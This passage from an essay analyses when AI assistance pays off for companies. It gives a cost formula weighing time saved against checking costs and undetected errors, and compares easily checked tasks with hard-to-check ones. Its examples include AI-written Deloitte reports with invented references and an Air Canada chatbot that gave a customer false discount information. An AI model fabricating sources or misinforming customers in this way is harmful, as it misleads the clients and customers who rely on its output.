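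Searching for each title in the reference list would have exposed the invented publications within hours. Three or four well-known cases can't show how often such errors occur, because nobody knows how many reports consultants have written with AI or how many errors have gone unnoticed. Surveys of executives about whether AI errors have reached clients or boards can't establish the rate either, because they measure what executives believe or remember, and executives can't report errors that nobody caught.

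### Cheap checks, and who pays for mistakes

The successes and the losses are easier to understand once the cost of checking and the cost of errors are part of the calculation. For a single task, the company's gain is roughly

gain = value of the time saved − k − q × L

As before, k is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an error; q is the probability that the output is wrong and the check fails to catch it. Suppose AI saves a consultant 30 minutes on a page of a report, worth $60, and checking the page takes 10 minutes, so k is $20. The company gains if undetected errors cost less than $40 a page on average. If L is $4,000 in refunds and lost business, q has to be below 1%. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, k rises to $50, q has to be below 0.25%, and AI is hardly worth using for that page.

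Support assistants do well on this measure. An agent can read a two-line suggestion in seconds and usually knows whether it fits, and a mistake often leads to nothing worse than another chat. The extraction systems that have worked in practice are similarly easy to check when reviewers see each value beside its source. In software development, automated tests can catch many faults with almost no effort. Questions of strategy or law have no such test, so a reviewer may have to repeat much of the work to check the answer.

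Who does the checking also matters. In the company that doubled its pull requests, developers saved time by writing code with AI, but their reviewers had twice as much to read. A study that timed only the code writing would have overstated the gain. Outsiders checked Deloitte's reports, though they had never agreed to do so.

People have less reason to check carefully when their errors harm someone else. Deloitte's client received the invented references, and Air Canada's customer bought a ticket expecting a discount. Deloitte's refund and the tribunal's order against Air Canada shifted part of the loss back to the companies, which could have prevented the errors. Neither amount was large, and most customers who get a wrong answer from a chatbot will never go to a tribunal.

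This explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence doesn't prove it, because no trial has yet varied how much work checking takes while keeping everything else the same. A company can test it on its own work by giving an assistant to half of a team and recording the hours reviewers spend on each half's output, along with the corrections and complaints that arrive in the following months.
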